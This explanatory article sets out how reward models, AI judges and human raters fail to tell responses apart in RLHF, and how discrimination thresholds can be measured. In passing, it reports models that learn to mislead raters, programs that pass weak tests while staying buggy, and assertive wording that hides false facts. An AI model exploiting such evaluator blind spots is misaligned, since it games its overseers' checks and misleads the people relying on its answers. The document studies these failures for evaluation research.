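# What human raters and reward models cannot tell apart, and how language models trained on their judgments respond

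## How language models are trained on judgments, and what a discrimination threshold is

Developers train large language models partly on judgments of quality. A person or another model compares responses to the same prompt, and training then makes the winning kind of response more likely. The model learns little about differences the judge doesn't notice. For example, two answers about the Amazon rainforest both call it the world's largest tropical rainforest and say it spans nine South American countries, but one lists Brazil and Peru among the nine and the other lists Brazil and Mexico. A rater with many such pairs to compare could easily mark them equal, since they match in length, tone and structure. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair as a template for inserting errors into correct answers, and tests automatic evaluators on the results.

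An evaluator is whatever scores a model's responses: a human rater, a learned reward model, or a language model that acts as a judge. True quality is how good a response is by the standard the evaluator ought to apply, and often only laborious checking can establish it. Checking the Amazon pair against an atlas takes seconds, but checking a legal memo or a thousand lines of code may take an expert a day.

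### The training loop

Developers usually train language models on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, described what became the standard form of the method. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. OpenAI made its own by fine-tuning GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written. The model then generates several responses to each prompt, and raters rank them. OpenAI used about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses at a time. Ranking saves labour because one ordering of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

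These pairs are the training data for the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that puts out a single number, and fit it using the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparison. Bradley-Terry assumes that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

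P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1.1 means about 75%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Fitting the reward model means minimising the following loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )

The loss is large when the loser has the higher score, and it shrinks as the winner's score rises above the loser's. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

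The last step trains the language model, which is called the policy. The policy writes a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI ran this step on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The reward model's score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for true quality. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy.

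Left alone, the last step tends to drive the policy toward odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, the reference model. In Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that its author keeps up to date, this is the commonest safeguard, present in most RLHF systems as of 2026. The quantity that training maximises becomes

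r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows quickly when the policy favours text that the reference model would almost never produce.

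The penalty limits how far the policy moves and is indifferent to whether the movement improves anything. The mathematics also shows what happens to a difference that the score leaves out. With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has a known form:

π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Two responses with equal scores therefore keep the relative odds they had before training. If the Peru and Mexico answers score the same, training doesn't change the policy's odds of choosing Mexico over Peru. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by about 1.1, while a gap of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

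### Where AI judges and rubrics come in

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, and one AI preference less than a cent. An AI judge can replace the raters by labelling the pairs of responses that developers use to fit a reward model, or it can replace both the raters and the reward model by scoring responses during training. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first documented large-scale use of AI preferences in training. A language model picks whichever of two responses better fits a written principle, and developers use its choices for training.

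Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but fairly unbiased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. The rule probably understates human bias, since people have systematic weaknesses too, but it does explain why switching from human to AI labels changes more than the cost. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of 1,600 summaries. For the seven AI judges with at least 7 billion parameters, estimates of quality correlated with human estimates at 0.41, but estimates of which items were hard to judge correlated at only 0.04. AI judges evidently find different items difficult than people do, so a developer who has studied where human raters struggle has learned little about where an AI judge will. The choice of AI judge also matters. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model under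 five different judges and found that the results varied substantially.

Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the specific prompt. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by a normalising total. Criteria for undesirable traits carry negative weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also tries a version in which the judge reads the whole list and returns one overall score.

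Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. One criterion requires exactly five artifacts, which any judge can count. Another requires accurate information, and the judge must still notice if, for example, an artifact's date is off by three centuries. The rubric specifies what to check but doesn't make it easier to check. Yes-or-no verdicts also make the scores somewhat coarser. The prompts in *Autorubric* (2026) have about seven criteria each. With seven criteria of equal weight, only eight scores are possible, and any two responses that satisfy the same criteria tie.

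For mathematics and code, a program can often check a model's work by running tests or comparing final answers. A program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats human feedback, AI feedback and these programs as variants of the same arrangement, in which training maximises the output of an evaluator that keeps only part of the information about quality. Its example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score.

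### The just noticeable difference

Psychologists have measured limits of this kind since the nineteenth century. Ernst Heinrich Weber had people compare lifted weights and found that the smallest increase they could notice, called the just noticeable difference, was a roughly constant fraction of the starting weight. Someone who needs 2 extra grams to notice a change at 100 grams needs about 4 at 200. The just noticeable difference is a statistical quantity because the same person will notice a given change on one trial and miss it on the next, so a figure for it means little without a detection rate. When people must choose between two options, guessing gives 50% correct answers, so experimenters often set the threshold at 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

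For text, an evaluator's discrimination threshold is similarly the smallest difference in true quality that the evaluator detects at a stated rate, such as in 75% of comparisons. The experimental method transfers well because a rater choosing between two responses is doing what Weber's subjects did with two weights. The method also works without a physical scale. In the 1920s the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to place things such as statements of opinion on a scale using only paired comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model is similar to Thurstone's but uses a slightly different curve.

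Test conditions affect thresholds as much for text as for weights. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and ten minutes to judge a program. A threshold measured under such limits depends on both the rater and the time allowed. It also depends on the kind of error, because a rater who spots every grammatical slip may miss every wrong date. Weber's constant fraction is the part we have least reason to expect to hold for text. One wrong fact may well be harder to find in a long answer than in a short one, but without measurements that is a guess.

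A larger difference between sound and text is that an error in a text has consequences whether or not the evaluator notices it. A sound engineer can ignore a change in loudness well below one decibel, because listeners will not hear it and only what they hear matters. One task in *RM-Bench* is to write a Python function that rounds a number to the nearest integer and sends halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong solution is shorter and tidier than the right one. It calls Python's built-in rounding function, and its longer versions include a false statement that this function rounds halves away from zero. Python 3 rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 14.5 becomes 14. A reviewer who tests only 14.3 and 14.7 will find nothing wrong.

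### Three faults that are easy to confuse

An evaluator can miss a real difference, report a difference where there is none, or respond to the wrong feature. These errors affect training differently and need different fixes, though people tend to call all of them "noise" or "inaccuracy".

A discrimination threshold describes a failure to detect a real difference. Liu and colleagues report one public reward model's scores for short accounts of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat both alive and dead. The correct account, which attributes the paradox to quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A copy with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" scored 4.47. The correct account ranks higher, but if we read the scores on the Bradley-Terry scale, it has only a 50.2% chance of winning, so training on scores like these would barely favour correct answers.

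The opposite fault is oversensitivity. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner, a question with several equally correct answers. One widely used reward model gave Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, scored slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8. A policy trained on these scores would learn to answer Djokovic, which is harmless here, but part of its training would go into learning a distinction that doesn't matter. Viswanathan and colleagues stress that such gaps don't simply average out like random noise, because a policy can learn whatever pattern lies behind them. Standard benchmarks are poor at revealing the problem because they mostly assume that one response is better than the others. A reward model can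 therefore agree with the annotators 94% of the time, as the best do on the benchmark RewardBench, and still give equally good responses very different scores.

The third fault is responding to the wrong feature. *RM-Bench* includes another version of the cat answer, with the same mistake about entanglement and an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. It scored 4.66, more than the correct answer, because the mistake lowered the score by only 0.01 while the extra clause raised it by 0.19. When the feature is length, formatting, confidence or tone, the fault is called a style bias. It is the most troublesome of the three in training because it shifts scores in the same direction on prompt after prompt.

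In practice, these faults overlap. Perhaps the reward model favoured Djokovic because the name is more famous, in which case its oversensitivity also comes from relying on a wrong feature. Holding quality fixed while varying the suspected feature would test this. Distinguishing the faults matters because a remedy for one can make another worse. Rounding the scores so that small gaps count as ties would remove some spurious preferences among equal answers, but it would also remove the 0.01 gap between superposition and entanglement.

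### How coarseness enters twice

Wen and colleagues distinguish between what developers want (such as a correct program), what human raters approve under time pressure, and what earns a high automatic score in training. Information about quality can be lost between the first and the second, and again between the second and the third.

The loss at the first stage shows up in how often raters disagree. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its researchers and hired labelers agreed on the best of four texts only 38% of the time when the task was positive sentiment and 46% when it was summarization. Guessing would give 25%. Some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, so these figures are not discrimination thresholds, but much of it could come from differences that people did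 not see.

The reward model then learns to give similar scores to responses that raters cannot tell apart. If a fraction p of raters choose A over B, the score gap that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on that pair is log( p / (1 − p) ). The gap is 1.1 if 75% choose A, 0.2 if 55% do, and zero if they split evenly, whatever the true difference. Raters' independent errors cancel out over many labels, so a reward model can in principle detect finer differences than any single rater, and it may also apply what it learned from easy pairs to hard ones. However, errors that most raters share do not cancel out.

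Fitting the reward model loses further distinctions, because the model has limited capacity and sees a limited sample of errors. OpenAI used reward models of 6 billion parameters, although the largest GPT-3 has 175 billion, partly to save computing power and partly because training at the larger size was unstable. When a reward model scores superposition and entanglement almost alike, we can't tell from the score alone whether the raters may not have known the physics or the model may have failed to learn it from their judgments. More expert raters would help in the first case but do little in the second.

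Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows unusually clearly how a reward can inherit its raters' limits, because they built the coarse score by hand. Their raters typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in a set that averaged 34. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one human's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49). It was a good proxy by the usual standard of agreement with people, but it gave full marks to any program whose bugs those two tests missed. Asking the same raters to check the finished model would not necessarily expose the problem. The paper on the 2019 experiment warns that approval from the people whose labels trained a model shows that the model has fitted their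 judgments, but not that those judgments capture what matters.

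## Stating and calculating an evaluator's threshold

To put a number on an evaluator's threshold, we need a curve that gives the chance of choosing the better response for every size of difference. The Bradley-Terry curve will do once it includes the evaluator's noise and the style of the two responses:

P(choosing the better response) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(gap + style advantage) / t ))

The gap is the difference in true quality between the two responses. The style advantage is what the better response gains from the evaluator's style bias, measured in the same units as quality. It is negative when the worse response has the more appealing style. The noise, t, measures how much the evaluator's judgments vary for other reasons. Agresti (1992) writes the Bradley-Terry model in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of one choice divided by the chance of the other, which is the easiest form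 to calculate with. Here the log-odds of choosing the better response are (gap + style advantage) / t.

A 75% detection rate means odds of 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so the threshold is 1.10t when style is equal. A stricter standard of 90% would double it to 2.20t.

If the worse response has better formatting, worth 1.5t, the gap must also make up for the formatting, so the threshold rises to 2.6t. At a gap of 1.10t, the evaluator then picks the better response only 40% of the time. With the same formatting advantage, a response that is worse by 0.4t wins 75% of its comparisons. If the formatting favours the better response in half of a test set and the worse response in the other half, overall accuracy reaches 75% at a gap of about 1.7t, which is not the threshold for either half.

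Researchers cannot observe t directly, but they can use two sets of comparisons to express it as a number of factual errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters compare answers in the same style, one of which has an extra factual error, and choose the more accurate answer 60% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41, so one error is worth 0.41t. That makes t about 2.5 errors and the threshold about 2.7 errors. The researchers then add headings and bullet points to the flawed answers, and raters choose the more accurate answer only 35% of the time. The log-odds fall by 1.02, so the formatting is worth about 2.5 errors, and the threshold against it is 5.2 errors. This calculation assumes that all errors count equally and that two count twice as much as one. Researchers could test the assumption with pairs in which one answer has two or three extra errors.

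A reward model's t describes variation across pairs, not across repeated scorings of the same pair, because the model normally gives the same response the same score every time. Among many pairs with the same gap, other features of the responses raise or lower the scores, and the curve gives the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly.

### Ties and unnoticed steps

On this curve even a tiny gap shifts the odds slightly, and the 75% mark is only a convention. An older theory gives the evaluator a definite threshold. Economists generally assumed that indifference is transitive, so someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must also be indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption because people can't discriminate perfectly. In the simplest semiorder, an evaluator prefers A to B only if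 A is better by more than a just noticeable difference, δ, and is indifferent if the gap between them is δ or less.

In Luce's example, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Someone prepares 401 cups that go from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The person can't tell any cup from the next but still prefers the first cup to the last.

Successive versions of a language model can form a similar series. Suppose each version is worse than the previous one by 0.2t. Raters comparing the two would prefer the older one 55% of the time, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise. After ten such steps the loss is 2t, and raters would prefer the first version to the last 88% of the time. Comparing every new version with a fixed early one therefore catches losses that comparisons with the previous version miss.

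But this works only if style stays constant. Suppose each version also gains 0.3t in style. Raters then slightly prefer the newer version at every step. After ten steps, they prefer the last version to the first 73% of the time, although the last version is worse by 2t.

A developer can also test whether an evaluator fits the semiorder model. If the evaluator prefers A to B and B to C, then under the model A is better than C by more than 2δ, so no fourth response can lie within δ of both A and C. An evaluator that rates some response equal to both A and C doesn't fit the model. Its judgments may be noisy, or it may judge different pairs by different features. The threshold can vary along the scale. Luce's theory includes a function that gives the just noticeable difference at each level of utility, so it could describe a rater who notices a small flaw in a poor answer but misses it in an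 excellent one.

In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper combined a limit with Bradley-Terry noise by letting judges declare ties. *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) describes their extra parameter as reflecting a judge's inability to discriminate between two items. With equal style, and with the gap meaning A's quality minus B's, the model is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(gap − δ) / t ))

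P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp( (gap + δ) / t ))

and a tie takes whatever probability is left. *The Rao-Kupper Model* (2023) gives the chance of a tie in terms of each item's strength, π, which here is exp(quality / t), and a parameter θ, which is exp(δ / t):

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) π_A π_B / ( (π_A + θ π_B)(π_B + θ π_A) )

For two equally good items, the probability of a tie is (θ − 1) / (θ + 1), so pairs of known equal quality are enough to estimate the threshold. If a judge declares a tie on half of them, θ is 3 and δ is 1.10t. When two responses differ in quality by 1.10t, the same judge would prefer the better one 50% of the time, prefer the worse one 10% of the time, and declare a tie 40% of the time. If the noise shrinks toward zero while δ stays fixed, the model becomes a semiorder.

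*A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* recommends letting raters declare ties, because a model without ties wastes the information in "no preference" answers. But a forced choice has advantages for measuring a threshold. In the example above, the judge still leans slightly one way in the tied cases. If the judge follows those leanings when forced to choose, the 40% of comparisons that were ties split 25 to 15 in favour of the better response, and total accuracy is 75%. Settling the ties by coin toss would give only 70%. Tie rates also depend on the judge's caution, since a cautious judge declares more ties than a bolder one who perceives the same differences.

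A forced choice gives a barely perceptible difference and an obvious one the same label, so the training data loses the strength of the preference. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to recover it from how long raters take, since quick choices tend to mean clear preferences. Raters differ in speed and tasks differ in complexity, so the method compares response times only within similar groups, such as the choices of one rater. On synthetic data, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with 61–83% as many comparisons. The response times in that experiment were simulated, so it doesn't show how informative real raters' speed is.

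### What more raters can repair

If each of 25 raters has a 55% chance of being right about a pair, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 69% of the time. With 45 raters, it is right about 75% of the time. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to a gap of 0.20t, so a panel of 45 has a threshold of about 0.20t, compared with 1.10t for a single rater. For panels of a few dozen or more, the threshold is roughly 1.35t / √n, where n is the number of raters, so halving it takes four times as many raters.

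None of this helps with a blind spot that all raters share. If nobody can see the difference and everyone guesses, a majority vote is right 50% of the time, whether there are 25 raters or 25,000. A shared style bias is worse, because voting amplifies whichever tendency the raters have in common. In the earlier example, formatting worth 1.5t reduced accuracy to 40% at a gap of 1.10t, and a majority vote of 25 such raters would be right only 15% of the time.

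A developer can't tell which of these situations applies from a single rater's accuracy. Suppose every rater scores 55% on a test set. They may each have a 55% chance of being right on every pair, in which case a majority vote of 25 raters is right 69% of the time. Or they may all recognise the better response in a tenth of the pairs and guess on the rest, in which case the majority also scores only 55%. Collecting several votes on each pair would separate the two cases. In the first, the share of correct votes on every pair would scatter around 55%. In the second, the votes would be unanimous on some pairs and split about evenly on the others.

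Raters on most real panels probably share some but not all of their errors. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is 0.1, 25 raters are equivalent to about 7 independent ones by a standard formula (25 / (1 + 24 × 0.1)). At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to no more than 10 independent raters. The same reasoning applies to a panel of AI judges, and judges built from similar models may well share more of their errors than people do.

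### How many pairs a test needs

An evaluator that is right 55% of the time is hard to tell from one that guesses. The usual approach is to fix two error rates in advance. A one-sided 5% test wrongly credits a guessing evaluator with some ability 5% of the time, and 80% power means that the test detects a real ability of the stated size 80% of the time. If the true accuracy is p, the number of pairs needed is about

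n = ( (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) )²

where 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. For p = 0.55 the answer is about 620.

| True accuracy | Gap, with equal style | Pairs needed | Accuracy of a majority of 25 independent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08t | 3,900 | 58% |
| 55% | 0.20t | 620 | 69% |
| 60% | 0.41t | 150 | 85% |
| 75% | 1.10t | 23 | over 99% |

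The number of pairs needed to distinguish an evaluator's accuracy from chance grows with the inverse square of its distance from 50%, so small tests can mislead. With 100 pairs, the test would fail to distinguish an evaluator with 55% accuracy from chance about three times in four. If a developer reported "no better than chance" after such a test, the result would usually reflect the test's small size.

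The 620 pairs must also be distinct. If 25 raters each judge the same 25 pairs, the result is 625 votes, but the votes on each pair all depend on how hard that pair is.

Measuring a threshold takes more data than showing that an evaluator beats chance. About 290 pairs with the same gap are enough to estimate an accuracy near 75% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. At that point on the curve, an error of 5 points in accuracy corresponds to about 0.27t, just over a quarter of the threshold. Testing several gap sizes is better, because a single size can't show whether the curve has the right shape.

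Overall accuracy on pairs with different gaps can't replace a measurement of the threshold, t. If half the pairs in a test set have a gap of 3t and half have a gap of 0.20t, the evaluator judges 95% of the first half and 55% of the second half correctly. Its overall accuracy is 75%, even though no pair has a gap near t.

### Discriminative ability and specificity

So far, one response has always been better than the other. Viswanathan and colleagues define two measures that also cover equally good responses. Both measures count two responses as tied if their scores differ by no more than a tolerance, ε.

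Discriminative ability at ε = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b )

Specificity at ε = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good )

Their Wimbledon question, which asks for any 2019 winner, is small enough to work through by hand. The list below has six correct answers and two wrong ones, with their scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model.

| Answer | Wimbledon 2019 | ArmoRM score |
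|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | won men's singles | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | won women's singles | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | won women's doubles | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | won women's doubles | 0.042 |
| Jack Sock | no title | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | won men's doubles | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | won men's doubles | 0.031 |
| Martina Hingis | no title | 0.031 |

Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives 12 unequal pairs. The other 16 pairs are equal, with 15 among the correct answers and one between the two wrong ones. At a tolerance of 0.008, the correct answer wins clearly in 7 of the 12 unequal pairs, so discriminative ability is 58%. Only 3 of the 16 equal pairs count as ties (the two women's doubles partners, the two men's doubles partners and the two wrong answers), so specificity is 19%. For Skywork V1, the reward model that scored Farah 18 points below Djokovic,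 Viswanathan and colleagues report a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25% at a tolerance of 3.

Raising the tolerance makes an evaluator recognise more equal pairs but separate fewer unequal ones. With no tolerance, ArmoRM ranks 9 of the 12 unequal pairs correctly but treats none of the 16 equal pairs as equal. With a tolerance of 0.02, it treats 8 of the equal pairs as equal but separates only 4 of the unequal ones. Each figure is therefore hard to interpret without the other and the tolerance.

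ArmoRM makes plain mistakes here, such as placing Sock above two champions. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that a reward model can be oversensitive even without such mistakes. They suppose that responses fall into classes of equal quality, and that the score is a linear function of the class plus an error smaller than half the distance between neighbouring classes. For example, wrong answers might score between −0.5 and 0.5, and correct answers between 0.5 and 1.5. Every correct answer then scores higher than every wrong one, so discriminative ability at zero tolerance is 100%. But specificity at zero tolerance is 0%, because two equally good answers almost never receive exactly the same score.

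Equally good answers can also receive very different scores. In this example, two correct answers could score 0.51 and 1.49, while a wrong answer scores 0.49. The gap between the two correct answers is 49 times the gap between the wrong answer and the lower-scoring correct one. A policy that already answers correctly could gain nearly a full point by changing whatever feature causes the scoring error, about as much as it would gain on average by replacing a wrong answer with a right one.

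A tolerance helps, but only up to a point. If the errors are spread evenly over their range and ε is measured in units of the distance between neighbouring classes, then for ε below 1

discriminative ability between neighbouring classes = 1 − ε² / 2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

A tolerance of 0.1 gives a discriminative ability of 99.5% and a specificity of 19%. The average of the two is highest at a tolerance of two thirds, where discriminative ability is 78% and specificity is 89%. In this idealised case, rounding each score to its class would raise both to 100%.

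With bell-shaped errors, the classes overlap and the ranking is no longer perfect, but the conflict remains. A reward model that ranks 94% of unequal pairs correctly at zero tolerance ranks 78% correctly when the tolerance is half the distance between classes, and its specificity at that tolerance is only 56%.

Viswanathan and colleagues also show that accuracy is an average of discriminative ability and specificity at zero tolerance, weighted by the shares of unequal and equal pairs respectively. A benchmark with no equal pairs therefore gives specificity no weight. If 30% of the pairs were equal, the perfect ranker in the example would score 70%.

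Public reward models show the same pattern. Viswanathan and colleagues tested four of them on questions from the benchmark RewardBench 2 that have several acceptable answers, using a tolerance of a tenth of the spread in scores on each prompt. Discriminative ability ranged from 93% to 99%, and specificity from 35% to 45%. They also averaged four scores from the same reward model, computing each with a small random part of the network switched off. This did not raise specificity for any of the four models, as one would expect if the errors come from stable preferences for certain features.

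The theory is soundest when a question has clearly right and wrong answers. Viswanathan and colleagues justify their classes partly by the limits of human perception, but the coffee cups example shows why perception alone can't define them. Classes of equal quality require equality to be transitive, and being indistinguishable to a rater is not a transitive relation. In a long series of essays, each imperceptibly worse than the last, there is no natural place to draw a line between classes. If quality is truly continuous, almost no two essays are exactly equal, which leaves nothing on which to measure specificity. Whoever builds the test must then decide which differences are too small to matter, and should base that decision on the consequences of an error rather than on what raters notice.

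## Testing human raters

To measure a rater's threshold, a researcher needs responses whose quality is already known. The researcher can plant errors in copies of answers that experts have checked, or collect mistakes that models made on questions with known answers. Planting errors lets the researcher control the size and position of each one, while models' own mistakes are closer to what raters see when they label training data.

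### Designing the test

A researcher can grade planted errors by their number or by their consequences. A drug dose that is 5% too high and one that is ten times too high each count as one error, but it should matter far more to a developer whether raters notice the second.

Thresholds also differ by kind of error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests AI reviewers with planted errors that could also be used to test people. They include a changed number in a paper's abstract (a 2.25-fold speed-up becomes 2.5-fold), a claim inflated beyond what the results support, and a reversed conclusion. A careful reader can find all of these by comparing one part of the paper with another. For *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), researchers planted errors in four of ten statements that a chatbot made about a dataset. Two statements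 misreported a correct calculation, and two relied on code that lacked a filtering step. A reader can catch a misreported calculation by comparing the statement with the result, but catching a missing filter requires noticing that a step was left out. Omissions may be particularly hard to spot in clinical notes too, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare.

Each rater should see only one version of an answer, because anyone who has read the correct version will recognise the change. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) prepared a correct, a slightly wrong and a badly wrong answer to each of 54 questions. Each participant judged answers to nine different questions, three at each level. To measure style bias as well, a researcher can write each answer in both plain and confident wording, with and without the error, keeping the facts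 the same across wordings. Four sizes of error in two styles make eight combinations, which require about 2,300 judgments at about 290 each. These judgments should cover as many different answers as the budget allows.

All raters should have the same time limits, tools and instructions, and should see the same labels, if any, on the text. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed four short Python files containing planted faults, with up to ten minutes for each file. Human programmers had written all the code, but a label attributed some passages to an AI tool. Eye tracking showed that reviewers looked at the more complex passages up to 60% longer when those passages carried the label. The researchers did not score whether reviewers found the faults, so the extra time may or may not have helped them find more.

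Overall accuracy is a poor summary of the results. If one answer in five is wrong, a rater who approves everything is 80% accurate. The researcher should therefore report the rate of misses (the share of wrong answers that raters accept) separately from the rate of false alarms (the share of right answers that they reject). Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate perception from caution, combines the two rates:

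d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into the matching point on the normal curve, and Φ does the reverse. If the rater's impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the rater would pick the right answer from a pair of one right and one wrong with probability Φ(d′/√2). Suppose one rater accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and a stricter rater accepts 60% and 31%. Both have a d′ of about 0.76 and would judge about 70% of pairs correctly, so they differ only in how readily they accept an answer. The 75% threshold corresponds to a d′ of 0.95.

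### Choosing the raters and the question

Experts should decide which answers are right, but the raters tested should be the people whose judgments will train the model, even if they are not very good at rating.

Crowd workers can be very poor at finding errors in AI-written text. For *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 of them to mark errors in short AI-written hotel summaries. Despite three pilot studies and a bonus for passing two attention checks, only 24% of the workers passed. One of the checks was a summary that described views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. In-house experts checked 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32 of them. Dropping workers who fail such checks gives cleaner data, but if the people who label the training data aren't filtered the same way, the measured threshold will be too low.

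Showing raters pairs of responses matches how most reward models get their data. It also removes differences in caution between raters, because each rater has to choose one response. But a planted error is easier to see next to the correct version, especially when the two copies differ in only one word. Independently written answers differ in nearly every sentence, so a threshold measured on near-identical pairs is probably too low for ordinary comparisons. Judging single answers avoids this problem and is closer to how people use AI at work. A doctor, for example, sees one draft reply and either sends it or corrects it.

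The researcher must also choose between asking for one overall score, which shows what raters reward, and asking for separate labels for each kind of error, which show what raters notice. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected both from separate groups of crowd workers. They also asked the people who had labelled errors for an overall score, and those scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely than scores from people who had not seen the list of error types. Asking the same person for both therefore makes overall scores look more sensitive to errors than they normally are.

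### Errors, overall scores and confident wording

In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by four language models and by people. One group of workers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. Another group checked it for ten kinds of error, including false facts, misrepresentation of the request ("inconsistency"), repetition and refusal to answer. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the rating from the errors and sets negligible weights to zero. Six kinds of error had some weight. Refusal lowered the rating most, and false facts and inconsistency lowered it much less. The four kinds with no weight were the rarest, so the result doesn't show that raters ignore them.

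The low weight on false facts could mean that raters didn't notice the errors, or that they noticed them but didn't much mind. The regression could also have underestimated the effect of false facts if the workers who checked for them missed many.

One test gives some reason to doubt the labels. The researchers sometimes paired a response with one that the model had written for a different prompt. Workers rated the mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. But they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither depends on the prompt and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. They apparently decided that the response was bad and then found faults to match. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar behaviour with more recent models. Evaluators often failed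 to separate correctness, relevance and support from sources, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser.

For the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new responses, some with a hidden instruction to sound cautious, assertive, simple or complex. They checked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below leave out refusals.

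| Wording | False facts: crowd | False facts: researchers | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The researchers found false facts at twice the rate in assertive responses as in cautious ones, while the crowd marked them at less than a third of the rate. The crowd found at most 57% of the false facts in cautious responses and 9% of those in assertive ones, even assuming that every error it marked was real. Part of the shortfall comes from the way the researchers combined the labels. Four workers judged each response, and the majority decided, with a tie counting as half. If each worker independently noticed a given error 30% of the time,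 this rule would give a rate of only 22%. That is close to the 21% for responses without an instruction, so individual workers may have noticed somewhat more errors than the table shows, but not enough to close the gap.

Ratings from a third group of workers showed a correlation with overall quality of 0.68 for assertiveness and 0.53 for complexity. The researchers point out that the direction is unclear, since good answers may sound more assertive. The wording of the question also makes the assertiveness result harder to interpret, because workers rated how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a good answer ought to be persuasive. Cautious responses were also far more likely to be refusals (24%, against 3.5% without an instruction), which may account for some of the correlation. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive at the same rated quality than Cohere's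 Command 52B, which was trained on preference scores by a different method. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the two models differ in many other respects.

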